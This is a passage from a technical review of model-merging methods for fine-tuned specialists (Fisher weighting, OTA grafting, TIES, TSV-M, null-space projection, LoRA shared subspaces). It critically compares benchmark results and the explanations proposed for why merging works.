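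A difference in overall scale also matters, even if the patterns match perfectly. If one specialist's v is four times as large as another's at every weight, Fisher weighting gives the first specialist 80% of the average. Some of this difference could be real, because one task's loss may be more sensitive than the other's, but some could come only from the different lengths of the runs.

For example, suppose all five Llama specialists had identical gradients, but the team didn't correct v for short runs. The precise instruction specialist would then receive about 7% of a merge weighted by v, and 12% of one weighted by the square root of v, instead of 20%. Matena and Raffel's per-model coefficients could cancel such an imbalance, but someone would first have to decide how much of it is an artefact.

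### What the merging scores show

Mahdavinia and colleagues merged their five specialists in several ways and tested the results with the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. They grouped its eight benchmarks into five capability scores:

- **Mathematics:** the mean of MATH and GSM8K
- **Code:** the mean of HumanEval and HumanEval+
- **Commonsense:** the mean of BBH and DROP
- **Instruction following:** IFEval
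- **Forgetting:** PopQA, where a higher score means the model has kept more of its factual knowledge

The overall score is the mean of these five. The first row of the table gives the highest score that any specialist reached in each column, calculated from the specialists' published results, so it doesn't represent a single model.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Instruction | Forgetting | Average |
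|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist in each column | 0.537 | 0.766 | 0.632 | 0.717 | 0.317 | 0.594 |
| Linear averaging | 0.459 | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.612 | 0.318 | 0.551 |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 0.446 | 0.686 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.318 | 0.541 |
| OTA weighting alone | 0.458 | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.590 | 0.318 | 0.536 |
| Tülu 3 model trained on all the data | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.295 | 0.605 |

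Linear averaging keeps about 85% of the best specialist's score in mathematics and instruction following and 94% in code, and it beats every specialist on commonsense. But it falls short of the model trained on all the data at once. OTA's full method, which also resets weights with less important changes to their base values, reached 0.582.

Neither form of curvature weighting improved on linear averaging, but the ranking of the three methods is less certain. Code accounts for about two thirds of linear averaging's lead over Fisher weighting and more than three quarters of its lead over OTA weighting. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. HumanEval+ uses the same tasks, so averaging the two scores barely reduces this error.

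If the specialists' curvatures were equal, all three methods would produce the same model. Their code scores differ by up to 5.8 points, so the merges were not identical. If the curvature estimates were accurate and the parabolic approximation held, a curvature-weighted merge should have a lower combined loss than the plain mean. If the lower scores from curvature weighting are more than noise, some other assumption must be wrong. The curvature estimates could be poor, interactions between weights could matter, or benchmark scores could be a poor guide to the loss.

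### A tie does not prove shared curvature

When curvature weighting brings no gain, shared curvature is only one possible reason. Lu and colleagues derive the gain from using curvature, in their notation η:

η = cᵀ H̄⁻¹ c, where c = average of (Hₜ − H̄)(dₜ − d̄).

Here Hₜ is the curvature matrix of specialist t, dₜ is its update, and the bars mark averages over the specialists. The gain is zero if all the curvatures are equal, all the updates are equal, or the differences in curvature are unrelated to the differences in the updates.

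As an example of the last case, suppose three specialists have curvatures of 3, 1 and 2 at one weight, and fine-tuning changed that weight by 1, 1 and −2. The plain mean of the changes is 0. The curvature-weighted mean is (3 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 2)/6 = 0, so the two merges agree even though the curvatures differ by up to a factor of three.

Poor estimates are another possible reason. Lu and colleagues merged eight image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, using three versions of the base model (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14). They computed the empirical Fisher for each specialist from its training data. TSV-M and EpiMer both merge the updates' strongest directions, but only EpiMer also uses curvature. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight tasks.

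| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 90.9% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Linear averaging | 65.3% | 71.0% | 79.1% |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 53.9% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| TSV-M (no curvature) | 82.2% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| EpiMer (with curvature) | 83.3% | 87.0% | 90.6% |

Fisher weighting lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points compared with the plain mean. If the specialists shared curvature, the two methods should have performed equally. EpiMer used the same Fisher estimates in a different way and did better than the same kind of merge without them, so the estimates contained useful information that weighting each weight separately did not use. This may be because a per-weight Fisher leaves out the interactions between weights. A difference in scale between the tasks could also have contributed.

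Fisher weighting has also beaten plain averaging in some comparisons. For each of three text-classification datasets, Matena and Raffel merged five BERT models fine-tuned on that dataset, and Fisher weighting beat the plain mean every time. It also improved merges between an image classifier and its fine-tuned versions. At the setting that worked best on unusual images, the Fisher merge was about 1% more accurate on ordinary images. Curvature weighting also improved Li and colleagues' T5 merge, though the result depended on when training stopped.

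Song and Zheng report in their survey, citing Matena and Raffel, that Fisher weighting consistently beats uniform averaging across task combinations. The later results on Llama and CLIP show that this does not always hold. The BERT result also fits poorly with the shared-curvature account. Models trained on the same data should have especially similar curvature, so Fisher weighting should gain little. However, different people trained the five BERT models with different settings, so their curvatures may have differed more than those of two runs with the same settings.

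### When curvature-aware merging wins

EpiMer, short for Epistemic Merging, is Lu and colleagues' own method. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Find the strongest directions of each specialist's update, 32 per specialist in the main results.
2. Combine them into one set of perpendicular patterns of weight changes.
3. Express every update, and every specialist's curvature, in terms of these patterns.
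4. Compute the curvature-weighted average of the updates, multiply it by the number of specialists and a scaling factor α, and convert it back into ordinary weights.

Each pattern involves many weights, so two patterns can interact even if the original Fisher has only one number per weight. The third step therefore produces a full table of curvatures, small enough to invert exactly. TSV-M uses the same patterns but treats them all as equally sensitive, so it is a good control for the effect of curvature.

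EpiMer beat TSV-M by 1.1 points on ViT-B/32, 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and 0.06 on ViT-L/14. It also raised the accuracy of the worst task by 0.8, 2.4 and 0.1 points. Most of the improvement over linear averaging came from the patterns and the scaling, which TSV-M also uses. On ViT-B/32, reducing α from 0.7 to 0.2 lowered TSV-M's accuracy from 82.2% to 63.0%, a far larger effect than curvature had.

EpiMer's advantage also depends on α. Lu and colleagues compared each method at its own best value of α. EpiMer's was 1.0, the largest in their published range, and at every smaller value TSV-M was more accurate on all three models. EpiMer might do better above 1.0, but the comparison doesn't show that curvature helps at every value of α.

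Lu and colleagues proposed η as a test of whether curvature is worth using. They first rescaled each specialist's curvature matrix to the same total, which removed differences in overall gradient size. As they kept more directions per specialist, η rose on each model, and EpiMer outperformed TSV-M throughout.

The test did worse across models, where ViT-L/14 had the largest η but the smallest gain. Lu and colleagues attribute this to TSV-M already being within 3.7 points of the separate specialists on that model, which left little room for improvement. So η measures how much the merge's idealised loss could improve, but it doesn't convert directly into accuracy.

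Mahdavinia and colleagues could run a similar test on the Llama specialists, because they saved both v and the weights. A small η would support their claim that the plain mean is nearly optimal. To show that shared curvature was the reason, they would also have to rule out other explanations for a small η.

### One low-loss region

An older explanation is that fine-tuned copies of one base stay in a single region of low loss, so the points between them also have low loss. In 2018, two research groups found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that straight paths of low loss connect networks that share the early part of their training. This property, called linear mode connectivity, matters more for merging because the average of two models lies on the straight line between them.

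*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) shows mathematically that if several checkpoints lie in one bowl-shaped region, the loss of their average is never higher than the average of their losses. The gap between the two depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, weighted by curvature.

This theorem assumes that all the checkpoints have the same loss function, but specialists have different ones. For example, suppose two models have a single weight each, 1 and −1, so the average model's weight is 0. If both models have the loss w², merging lowers the loss from 1 to 0. If their losses are instead (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², merging raises the loss on each task from the specialist's 0 to 1. The curvature and the distance between the models are the same in both cases, so they don't determine on their own whether merging helps.

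For specialists, the low-loss account therefore needs a stronger assumption, that each task's loss stays low at the other specialists' weights. Lu and colleagues assume this explicitly. The Llama specialists fit this assumption poorly, since the mathematics specialist is far worse than the precise instruction specialist at following checkable instructions. Even so, there could be no sharp rise in loss along the straight line between their weights.

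A common base doesn't guarantee a good average either. Lu and colleagues' plots showed the CLIP specialists in regions where the loss changes little, but on ViT-B/32 the specialists' plain average was about 26 points less accurate than the separate specialists. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* reports that training with too high a learning rate can also make merging fail. Models from different bases generally need their neurons matched before averaging is useful.

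*Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives an upper limit on a merged model's error on new data, which depends on how flat the loss is around that model. Flatness means low curvature, whether or not the pattern of curvature matches between tasks, so it is different from shared curvature.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, calculate interference between tasks more directly. They approximate the model as linear in its weights near the base. Adding another task's update τ, scaled by α, then changes the model's internal representation of task t's data by

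α² · τᵀ Gₜ τ,

where Gₜ is a curvature matrix for task t, computed at the base model. What matters is therefore how sensitive one task is along the other task's update. Suppose two tasks both have curvatures of 100 and 1 for two weights. A code update of 0.1 to the first weight disturbs mathematics by 1, but the same update to the second weight disturbs it by only 0.01. The tasks have identical curvature, and the amount of interference still differs 100-fold.

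Porrello and colleagues add this quantity as a penalty while training each specialist, which discourages changes to weights that matter to the other tasks. They report state-of-the-art results when adding together the updates of image classifiers. The penalty uses curvature to change the specialists before they are merged, so its success doesn't depend on them having the same curvature.

### Updates as gradients

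Merging may also work because it approximates training on all the tasks at once. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, study training in which every step uses a task's whole dataset. After one step with learning rate s, the update for task t is exactly

−s · (gradient of task t's loss at the base model).

Adding up the updates of several tasks therefore gives the same model as one training step on the sum of their losses. Averaging five updates is the same as taking that step with a fifth of the learning rate. This result does not depend on shared curvature.

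With more steps, the specialists move away from the base and their gradients no longer match those of joint training. The resulting difference between the merged and jointly trained models grows with the square of the learning rate, and it depends on the tasks' curvature and how much their gradients disagree. Curvature therefore matters here too, but as a source of error in the merge.

The paper tests the idea on seven image-classification tasks. Merging models after one pass through their data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The first pass usually produced the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five passes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the first. Brief training therefore gives most of the direction that a merge uses.

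Mahdavinia and colleagues' specialists also trained for a single pass, but that pass took hundreds or thousands of steps, and the exact result covers only one. The training used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly. The gradient account is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the Llama merges. It fits the finding that the jointly trained Tülu 3 model beat all the merges, since a merge only approximates joint training.

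### Noise during training

Two models can be equally accurate but merge differently because of how much randomness their training involved. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* summarises this randomness in an effective noise scale, roughly

learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum)),

multiplied by how much the gradients vary between examples. Momentum is the share of earlier gradients that the optimiser keeps in each step.

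In most of the experiments, the researchers merged pairs of image classifiers that they had trained from scratch on the same task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, merging raised accuracy by a median of 1.2 points for models trained with a learning rate of 0.2, but by 0.2 points for models trained with a rate of 0.01. The separate models were about 75% accurate in both cases. Reducing the batch size from 256 to 16 raised the gain from almost nothing to about 1 point. The gain peaked at a moderate noise scale and fell beyond it.

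Higher learning rates also made merging more effective in a two-layer language model trained on children's stories. CLIP specialists trained on different tasks merged best when trained with moderately high noise, but they merged poorly with models trained at a different noise level. This could matter for the Llama merge, because the precise instruction specialist's higher learning rate gave it about twice the noise scale of the others.

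Noise is compatible with the curvature explanation. Earlier research links noisier training to flatter regions of the loss, so noise could be one reason curvature is low enough for merging to succeed. But most of the gains are only about a point and come from merging models trained on the same task, so they provide little evidence about why an average of five specialists keeps five different skills.

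### What predicts a good merge

*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared possible predictors of merging success. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs of specialists with five methods. For each pair, they computed 28 measurements before merging, covering the updates' size and direction, their rank and overlap, the models' activations, and their gradients. They fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to predict how much accuracy the merged model kept. For each task, they fitted the sum on the pairs that did not include that task and tested it on the pairs that did.

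The predicted and actual results correlated at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the CLIP version. The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients, measured on ten examples per task. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods. For plain weight averaging on ViT-B/16, removing the gradient measurements lowered the correlation from 0.59 to 0.38. Pairs also merged better if their updates were close together and acted on similar input directions.

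These results fit the gradient account, but they don't test it against shared curvature, because none of the 28 measurements is of curvature. The gradient distance also depends on both direction and size, so a pair with very different gradient sizes has a large distance even if both gradients point the same way. Such a pair would probably also have very different values of v. The cosine between gradients, which ignores size, had a much smaller weight in the fitted sums. Comparing curvature similarity and gradient distance on the same pairs would show which predicts merging better.

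Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also tried to produce the effect by fine-tuning new specialists with a penalty on large gradients, which keeps models closer to the base. These specialists merged slightly better on average, though the researchers describe this as a toy experiment.

### Merging publicly available models

Most of these explanations come from work on image classifiers, whose tasks are clearly separate. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested language models that other people had fine-tuned for various, sometimes overlapping purposes. They used two Llama and two Qwen3 models with three to eight billion weights, and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged 2 to 12 versions at a time with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks.

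Task arithmetic, which adds the updates to the base model, was both the simplest and the most reliable method. Merges of six or more versions always beat the base model, although only a quarter of the individual versions did. The gains were small, averaging about 1% for merges of all 12 versions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the merges never beat the best individual version. Hitit and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic sums the updates instead of averaging them, so these results support simple merging in general more than linear averaging in particular.

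TSV-M, which did so well on CLIP, did badly on language models. When it merged all 12 versions, the result was worse than the base model in every case, by about 2.4% on average. Another method that reshapes the updates' singular values lost about 5.4%. Both methods moved the weights much further from the base than task arithmetic did, and Hitit and colleagues suggest that this took the merged models out of the base model's low-loss region.

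They didn't test any curvature-weighted method. Since EpiMer uses the same patterns as TSV-M, its success on image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

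## Which differences matter when specialists are merged?

A specialist can lose most of its weight changes from fine-tuning and still keep its skill. Leaving out the unimportant changes can improve a merge, because they might cancel changes that another specialist needs. The largest changes are often not the important ones. Changes that several specialists share are harder to judge, because some merges get worse when these changes are counted several times and others get worse when they are lost.

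### Scoring each change

Mahdavinia and colleagues choose which changes to keep with a method they call Fast Fisher Grafting. Grafting means resetting some of a specialist's weights to their values in the base model. For each specialist, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the specialist's weights to get the change in each weight.
2. Square each change and multiply it by the weight's second moment, v.
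3. Rank all the weights in the model by this score and keep the changes with the highest scores, for example the top 40%.
4. Reset every other weight to its base value.

If the loss is approximated by a parabola, resetting a weight with curvature h raises the loss by ½ · h · d², where d is the change from fine-tuning. Grafting uses v in place of h and drops the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the ranking. Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method, uses the same formula to estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were set to zero.

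Suppose the mathematics specialist has only four weights:

| Weight | Change | v | Score (change² × v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 1 | 0.010 |
| B | −0.05 | 2 | 0.005 |
| C | +0.04 | 25 | 0.040 |
| D | +0.02 | 50 | 0.020 |

If we keep half of the changes, grafting keeps C and D, while a rule based on the size of the change keeps A and B. Weight A changed the most, but its loss curve is so flat that resetting it raises the loss a quarter as much as resetting C.

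Multiplying all of a specialist's v values by a constant does not change the ranking. Grafting therefore depends on the pattern of v within each specialist but not on its overall scale, which is less reliable than the pattern.

The score might also work for a reason unrelated to curvature. Adam divides each step by √v, so if v and the learning rate stayed constant during a run, the total change in a weight would be roughly the learning rate times the sum of its gradients, divided by √v. The score squares this change and multiplies it by v, which cancels the division. It would then be roughly the square of the product of the learning rate and the summed gradient. Good results from grafting are therefore only weak evidence that v measures curvature.

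### Averaging what remains

After grafting, the full method, OTA, averages the specialists' changes at each weight in proportion to √v:

merged change = sum of (√v × kept change) / sum of √v.

Both sums include every specialist. A specialist that has reset the weight counts as a change of 0, which dilutes the changes the others kept.

Suppose mathematics training changed a weight by +0.04, four other specialists changed it by −0.01 each, and all five have the same v. The plain mean is 0, so the mathematics change disappears. If grafting resets the four small changes, the merged change is 0.04/5, or 0.008, which is a fifth of the original mathematics change.

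TIES, a widely used merging method, avoids this dilution. It trims each update to its largest changes, then at each weight averages only the remaining changes whose sign has the larger total magnitude. In the example, trimming the four small changes would leave the full 0.04 as the merged change. But if three specialists kept changes of +0.04, +0.02 and −0.05, the positive changes would total 0.06 against 0.05 for the negative one. TIES would then use +0.03 and discard the −0.05, the largest change of the three.

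### Results on the five Llama specialists

Mahdavinia and colleagues merged their specialists with several methods that discard some of the weight changes. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, while Breadcrumbs discards both the largest and the smallest.

| Method | Average | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Instruction | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
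| DARE | 0.417 | 0.335 | 0.619 | 0.450 | 0.470 | 0.212 |
| Breadcrumbs | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.722 | 0.547 | 0.529 | 0.260 |
| Grafting, then plain averaging | 0.560 | 0.458 | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.318 |
| TIES | 0.565 | 0.475 | 0.748 | 0.654 | 0.629 | 0.318 |
| Full OTA method | 0.582 | 0.504 | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.315 |
| Tülu 3 model trained on all the data | 0.605 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.295 |

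The full method keeps about 94% of the best specialist's score in mathematics and 93% in instruction following, compared with about 85% for plain averaging. It slightly beats the code specialist on code. It scores lower than the jointly trained model on all three tasks.

The improvement seems to come from combining grafting with √v weighting, which together raise the average score by 0.031 over plain averaging without grafting (0.551). Grafting alone adds less than 0.01, all of it from the code score, where the margin of error is large. Weighting by √v alone lowers the average by 0.015. The paper credits most of the gain to grafting because grafting with plain averaging (0.560) beats √v weighting without grafting (0.536), but that comparison leaves out plain averaging without grafting.

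After grafting, √v weighting raised the mathematics score by 4.6 points and the instruction-following score by 6.3. This fits poorly with the claim that shared curvature makes plain averaging nearly optimal, since √v weighting would change nothing if the specialists' curvatures were equal. One possible reason for the gains is that a specialist tends to keep a change where its own v is high, so weighting by √v dilutes that change less. The remaining differences in curvature would then matter, even though the heatmaps look alike. But the evidence is one merge of one set of specialists, and the instruction-following score comes from only about 500 prompts.

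The method also works with much less stored information. Mahdavinia and colleagues replaced each specialist's v with the sums of its rows and columns, which reduced storage from 29.9 GB to 12.6 MB. The average score fell from 0.582 to 0.571, with almost all of the drop in instruction following.

### How many changes to keep

The share of changes to keep has to differ between specialists. For each one, Mahdavinia and colleagues looked for the smallest share that preserved its performance on its own subject. When they used one share for all five, OTA and TIES did no better than plain averaging. Tuning each specialist separately requires extra tests at several settings. The paper doesn't describe separate data for these tests, so the researchers may have used the same benchmarks to choose the settings and to compare the merges.

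They also tested grafted specialists before merging them. The code specialist scored 0.834 on HumanEval with 20% of its changes kept, compared with 0.788 with all of them. The mathematics specialist scored 32.5% on MATH with 40% of its changes kept, compared with 31.6% with all of them. They suggest that grafting acts as a regulariser by removing noisy changes that help only on the training data.

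The code gain is modest, at about eight more tasks out of 164 with the best of several settings. The base model probably had most of this ability already, so returning weights to their base values was unlikely to remove it.

The comparison with size-based selection is better evidence for the score. With only 1% to 5% of its changes kept, the precise instruction specialist did 10 to 16 points better on IFEval with the changes selected by grafting than with the largest ones.

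Selecting weight changes by size can still reduce conflicts. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) combines an update from supervised fine-tuning with one from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The two updates often changed the same weight in opposite directions, and keeping only the largest changes greatly reduced these conflicts. The supervised update was also much larger, so it could dominate a simple sum. After trimming, the method scales each update back up to its original norm, which grafting doesn't do.

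### Where the important changes are

When 40% of all changes to the mathematics specialist are kept, grafting spreads its resets across the layers much less evenly than a rule based on size does. Grafting resets between 18% and 99% of each matrix, while the size rule resets between 45% and 72%.

| Matrix in the mathematics specialist | Share reset by grafting | Share reset by size |
|---|---|---|
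| Query, first layer | 99% | 70% |
| Value, fifth layer | 18% | 58% |

Both rules reset the most changes in the early and late layers and the fewest in the middle, but they differ on the attention matrices. The changes to the query and key matrices are the largest but have low scores, so grafting resets most of them. It keeps many more of the smaller changes to the value and output matrices. Adam's scaling could explain this, because it lets weights with small gradients move a long way.

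Grafting also tends to reset whole rows. In the query matrices of the first two layers and two of the last three, it resets more than 85% of the rows completely. We would expect this if v has bands, since a row with very low v gives low scores to all its weights. *CASS* (2026) imposes such structure deliberately, with masks that keep or drop groups of weights according to how much they contribute to the task.

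Among the first layer's query and key matrices, Mahdavinia and colleagues report one case in which the mathematics, code and precise instruction specialists all reset the same 97.8% of the weights. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because if each specialist reset a random 99% of a matrix, all three would reset the same weights in about 97% of it. The heatmaps are better evidence, because the few changes that survive lie in nearly the same columns for all three specialists. Fine-tuning on different subjects seems to adjust how the first layer uses the same few entries of the token vector.

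In layers 1 to 16, the kept changes in the value and output matrices overlap heavily between specialists and show no clear pattern. But in layers 17 to 31, each matrix divides into one region where the specialists keep the same changes and another where they share almost none. Each attention head, one of 32 parallel units in the layer, has its own block of neighbouring columns in the output matrix. Mahdavinia and colleagues conclude that some heads serve all the specialists while others serve only one.

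This is plausible, but a mask shows only where the important changes are, not what a head does. The two regions also appear to some extent in layers 1 and 2, where specialised heads would be more surprising. A direct test would reset one head's changes in the mathematics specialist and check whether the model's mathematics score falls more than its other scores.

### Removing directions that other specialists use

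Grafting and TIES both treat each weight separately, but two updates can interfere along a direction that involves many weights. Xia addresses this with joint null-space projection, which merges each weight matrix as follows:

1. Find the 16 strongest input directions of each specialist's update.
2. For each specialist, collect the directions found for all the others.
3. Remove from that specialist's update everything that lies along the collected directions.
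4. Add what remains of all the updates to the base weights.

The method needs no data and gives the same result whatever the order of the specialists.

The table applies three merging rules to updates with two inputs and one output, using one direction per specialist.

| Mathematics update | Code update | Sum | Mean | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
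| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.4, 1.8) |

In the top row, the updates use different inputs. The sum and the projection keep both updates at full strength, while the mean halves them. In the middle row, both specialists need the same change. The mean applies it correctly, the sum applies it twice, and the projection removes it.

The bottom row shows a partial overlap. For the input (3, 1), the mathematics specialist's own update produces 10, while the sum produces 12, the mean 6 and the projection 9. For the input (0, 1), the code specialist's update produces 2, while the sum produces 3, the mean 1.5 and the projection 1.8. The projection is closest to the specialist's output in both cases because it loses a little of each update instead of adding unwanted parts of the other.

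Xia's main test used the eight image classifiers fine-tuned from the CLIP model ViT-B/16. The projection averaged 89.45% accuracy, compared with 77.57% for TIES and 75.23% for a scaled sum of the updates. It also beat TIES by 9 to 13 points on a separate set of specialists for three versions of CLIP. Each task kept its own classifier in these tests, so using the merged model still required knowing which task an image belonged to.

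The projection's lead over methods that also work with directions is much smaller. Xia's implementation of TSV-M reached 87.22%, and WUDI, which removes shared components from the updates, reached 88.47%. Xia's implementations of TSV-M and a similar method, AlphaMerging, scored about two to three points below their published results. AlphaMerging's published score, 89.9% on different specialists, is slightly above the projection's. Xia also chose the number of directions based on accuracy on the same eight tasks.

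### Why shared directions can hurt a merge

A control experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing directions that all the specialists share. Xia added up the eight updates and removed the 16 strongest input directions of the sum. This simpler method reached 86.51% and achieved about three quarters of the projection's gain over TIES.

*When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) explains why shared directions can be harmful even when the specialists agree. Adding updates that share a component counts that component several times. For eight updates of equal size with a cosine of 0.083 between each pair, as in Xia's classifiers, the sum contains each update at about 1.6 times its proper strength (1 + 7 × 0.083). The excess is concentrated in a few of the strongest directions, which then dominate the merged model.

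Their remedy keeps the directions of the merged update and changes only its singular values. For each output direction, it measures how strongly the merge reproduces each specialist's effect, then shrinks the singular values of the directions that are too strong. This improved plain addition of updates by 13.0%.

Averaging has the opposite weakness. The mean of five updates preserves a component that all five share, but shrinks a component found in only one specialist to a fifth of its size. Neither rule handles both kinds of change well. Ideally, a merge would count the shared part once and add the specialised parts in full.

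### The failure on RoBERTa

The projection failed on language models. Xia merged eight RoBERTa-large specialists, each fine-tuned on one of the GLUE tasks, and compared the average scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Joint null-space projection | 31.43 |
| Sum of the updates | 39.76 |
| Sum of the updates × 0.2 | 59.70 |
| Sum without its 16 strongest input directions | 63.28 |
| Common part averaged, remainder projected and added | 69.45 |

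The projection did worse than the scaled sum partly because it applies the updates at full strength. But it also did worse than the unscaled sum. Overlap doesn't explain this, since the RoBERTa updates overlapped slightly less than the CLIP ones. The amount removed doesn't explain it either, since the projected updates kept more of their combined size on RoBERTa (42.7%) than on CLIP (30.4%).

Xia suggests, but did not test, that the removed directions carry structure that every language task needs. The last row of the table fits this idea. For that merge, Xia split each update into a part along eight common directions and a remainder, averaged the common parts so that they counted once, and projected only the remainders. This scored 38 points higher than the original projection.

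The fourth row complicates the explanation, because deleting the sum's strongest directions raised its score by more than 23 points. Losing shared directions therefore can't be harmful in itself. They may be useful at normal strength but damaging at eight times that strength. If so, the projection's extra damage must come from other directions it removes or from strong ones it leaves in the sum.

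The repair also works unevenly. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, it scored 31.5, while the plain sum scored 80.4. Xia tried five sizes for the common part and reports the best result. Xia describes the method as a repair rather than a contribution. The experiments can't separate the effect of language from differences in architecture, training objective or scale.

The same overlap can therefore help one merge and harm another. Zhou and colleagues similarly found, when predicting how well pairs of CLIP specialists would merge, that some measurements that predicted success under one merging method predicted failure under another. On average, two methods shared only 64% of their five most important predictors.

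For the Llama specialists, the most likely shared changes come from the chat format, which all five training sets use. A merged model needs only one copy of those changes, which plain averaging would keep but projection would tend to delete. This could be one reason plain averaging does better on the Llama specialists than on CLIP, but nobody seems to have tested the projection on models that generate text.

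### Staying close to the specialists does not give the best merge

If specialists share structure, it seems sensible to merge them in a way that preserves it. In *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on the weights. They computed the angles between the rows of each attention and feed-forward matrix, and measured how far a merged model's angles were from those of its specialists.

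The main test used five Llama 3.1 8B specialists for code, mathematics, science, commonsense and social reasoning. Each was trained with orthogonal fine-tuning, which restricts training to rotations of the weight matrices. The table gives the average score across the five subjects.

| Model | Average score | Distance from the specialists' angles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.19 | Smaller than DiGA |
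| Sum of the updates (task arithmetic) | 54.04 | Smaller than DiGA |
| DiGA | 58.60 | Intermediate |
| TSV-M | 56.18 | Much larger than DiGA |
| TIES | 55.82 | Much larger than DiGA |
| Separate specialists | 59.32 | – |

DiGA, the method Wang and colleagues propose, splits each update into a part that rotates the base weights and a part that changes them in other ways, and merges the two kinds of part separately. The split contributed little, since the same averaging rule scored 58.24 without it.

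The best merge fell somewhere between the closest to the specialists and the furthest from them. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good merge has to reorganise some of the specialists' structure, and that similarity to the specialists shouldn't be the goal. They saw similar effects in specialists trained with LoRA.

The base model's position shows why closeness is a poor target. Rotations preserve angles, so these specialists should have nearly the same angles as the base, and a merge can score well on closeness by changing the base very little. The test also compares only a handful of methods. It measures the angles between weights, not curvature, so it doesn't show whether a merge should preserve the specialists' curvature.

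How the specialists were trained may matter more than the merging rule. The best merge of the rotated specialists scored within a point of the separate specialists. Five fully fine-tuned specialists made from Llama 3.2 3B averaged 54.49 separately, but their best merge, also made with DiGA, scored 41.09. The merged model matched the multilingual specialist's score, but safety fell from 83.38 to 48.37 and instruction following from 39.93 to 25.32. The two groups also differ in base model and subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training method.

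## What else carries over between models with the same base?

Interpretability tools and hidden behavioural traits carry over between models with the same base, mainly because the models still have similar weights. Storing and training many LoRA specialists efficiently depends on shared update directions. Shared curvature matters least. The one large saving that involves curvature requires a regular pattern within each specialist, but the specialists don't need to match each other.

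### Compressing the curvature records

Mahdavinia and colleagues cut each specialist's second-moment record from 29.9 GB to 12.6 MB by keeping only row and column sums. From these sums, they estimate the value in row i and column j as

(sum of row i) × (sum of column j) / (sum of all values).

Suppose the matrix has rows (90, 10) and (30, 2). The row sums are 100 and 32, the column sums are 120 and 12, and the total is 132. Multiplying each row sum by each column sum and dividing by the total gives estimated rows of (90.9, 9.1) and (29.1, 2.9). The large values barely change, but the smallest is 45% too high. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this estimate requires storing 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

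This works because each specialist's second moments form bands, and it would work equally well if two specialists had bands in different places. If the specialists share curvature, using one record for all five could in principle save more. But with a common record, weighting by √v is the same as plain averaging, so the record would only help to choose which changes to keep.

### Training new specialists on a fixed basis

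For LoRA specialists, the saving can extend to the updates themselves. Kaushik and colleagues stored 500 Mistral LoRAs in 19 times less space as coefficients on a common basis. Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, also train new tasks on such a basis. Their method, Share, writes the update to a weight matrix as

D = (βE)(αF)ᵀ,

where the columns of β are output directions and the columns of α are input directions. Both stay frozen, and training changes only the small coefficient matrices E and F. When a new task arrives, Share works as follows:

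1. Train a few temporary directions and their coefficients on the new task's data.
2. Rebuild the LoRA factors of all earlier tasks from the current basis and stack them with the new ones.
3. Find the strongest directions of the stack, which become the new basis.
4. Recalculate every task's coefficients by projection, which needs no training data.

In the main language test, a model with 125 million weights learned six GLUE tasks one after another. The table lists the tasks in that order. Scores are correlations for CoLA and STS-B and accuracy for the rest, all multiplied by 100. The last column gives the scores with a final round of tuning the coefficients.

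| Task | Separate LoRAs | Share | Share with final tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 59.56 | 55.99 | 59.81 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 86.76 | 68.38 | 86.99 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 77.61 | 73.29 | 77.62 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 90.81 | 88.91 | 90.80 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 92.53 | 91.95 | 92.66 |
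| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 93.35 | 93.58 | 93.39 |
| Average | 83.43 | 78.69 | 83.44 |

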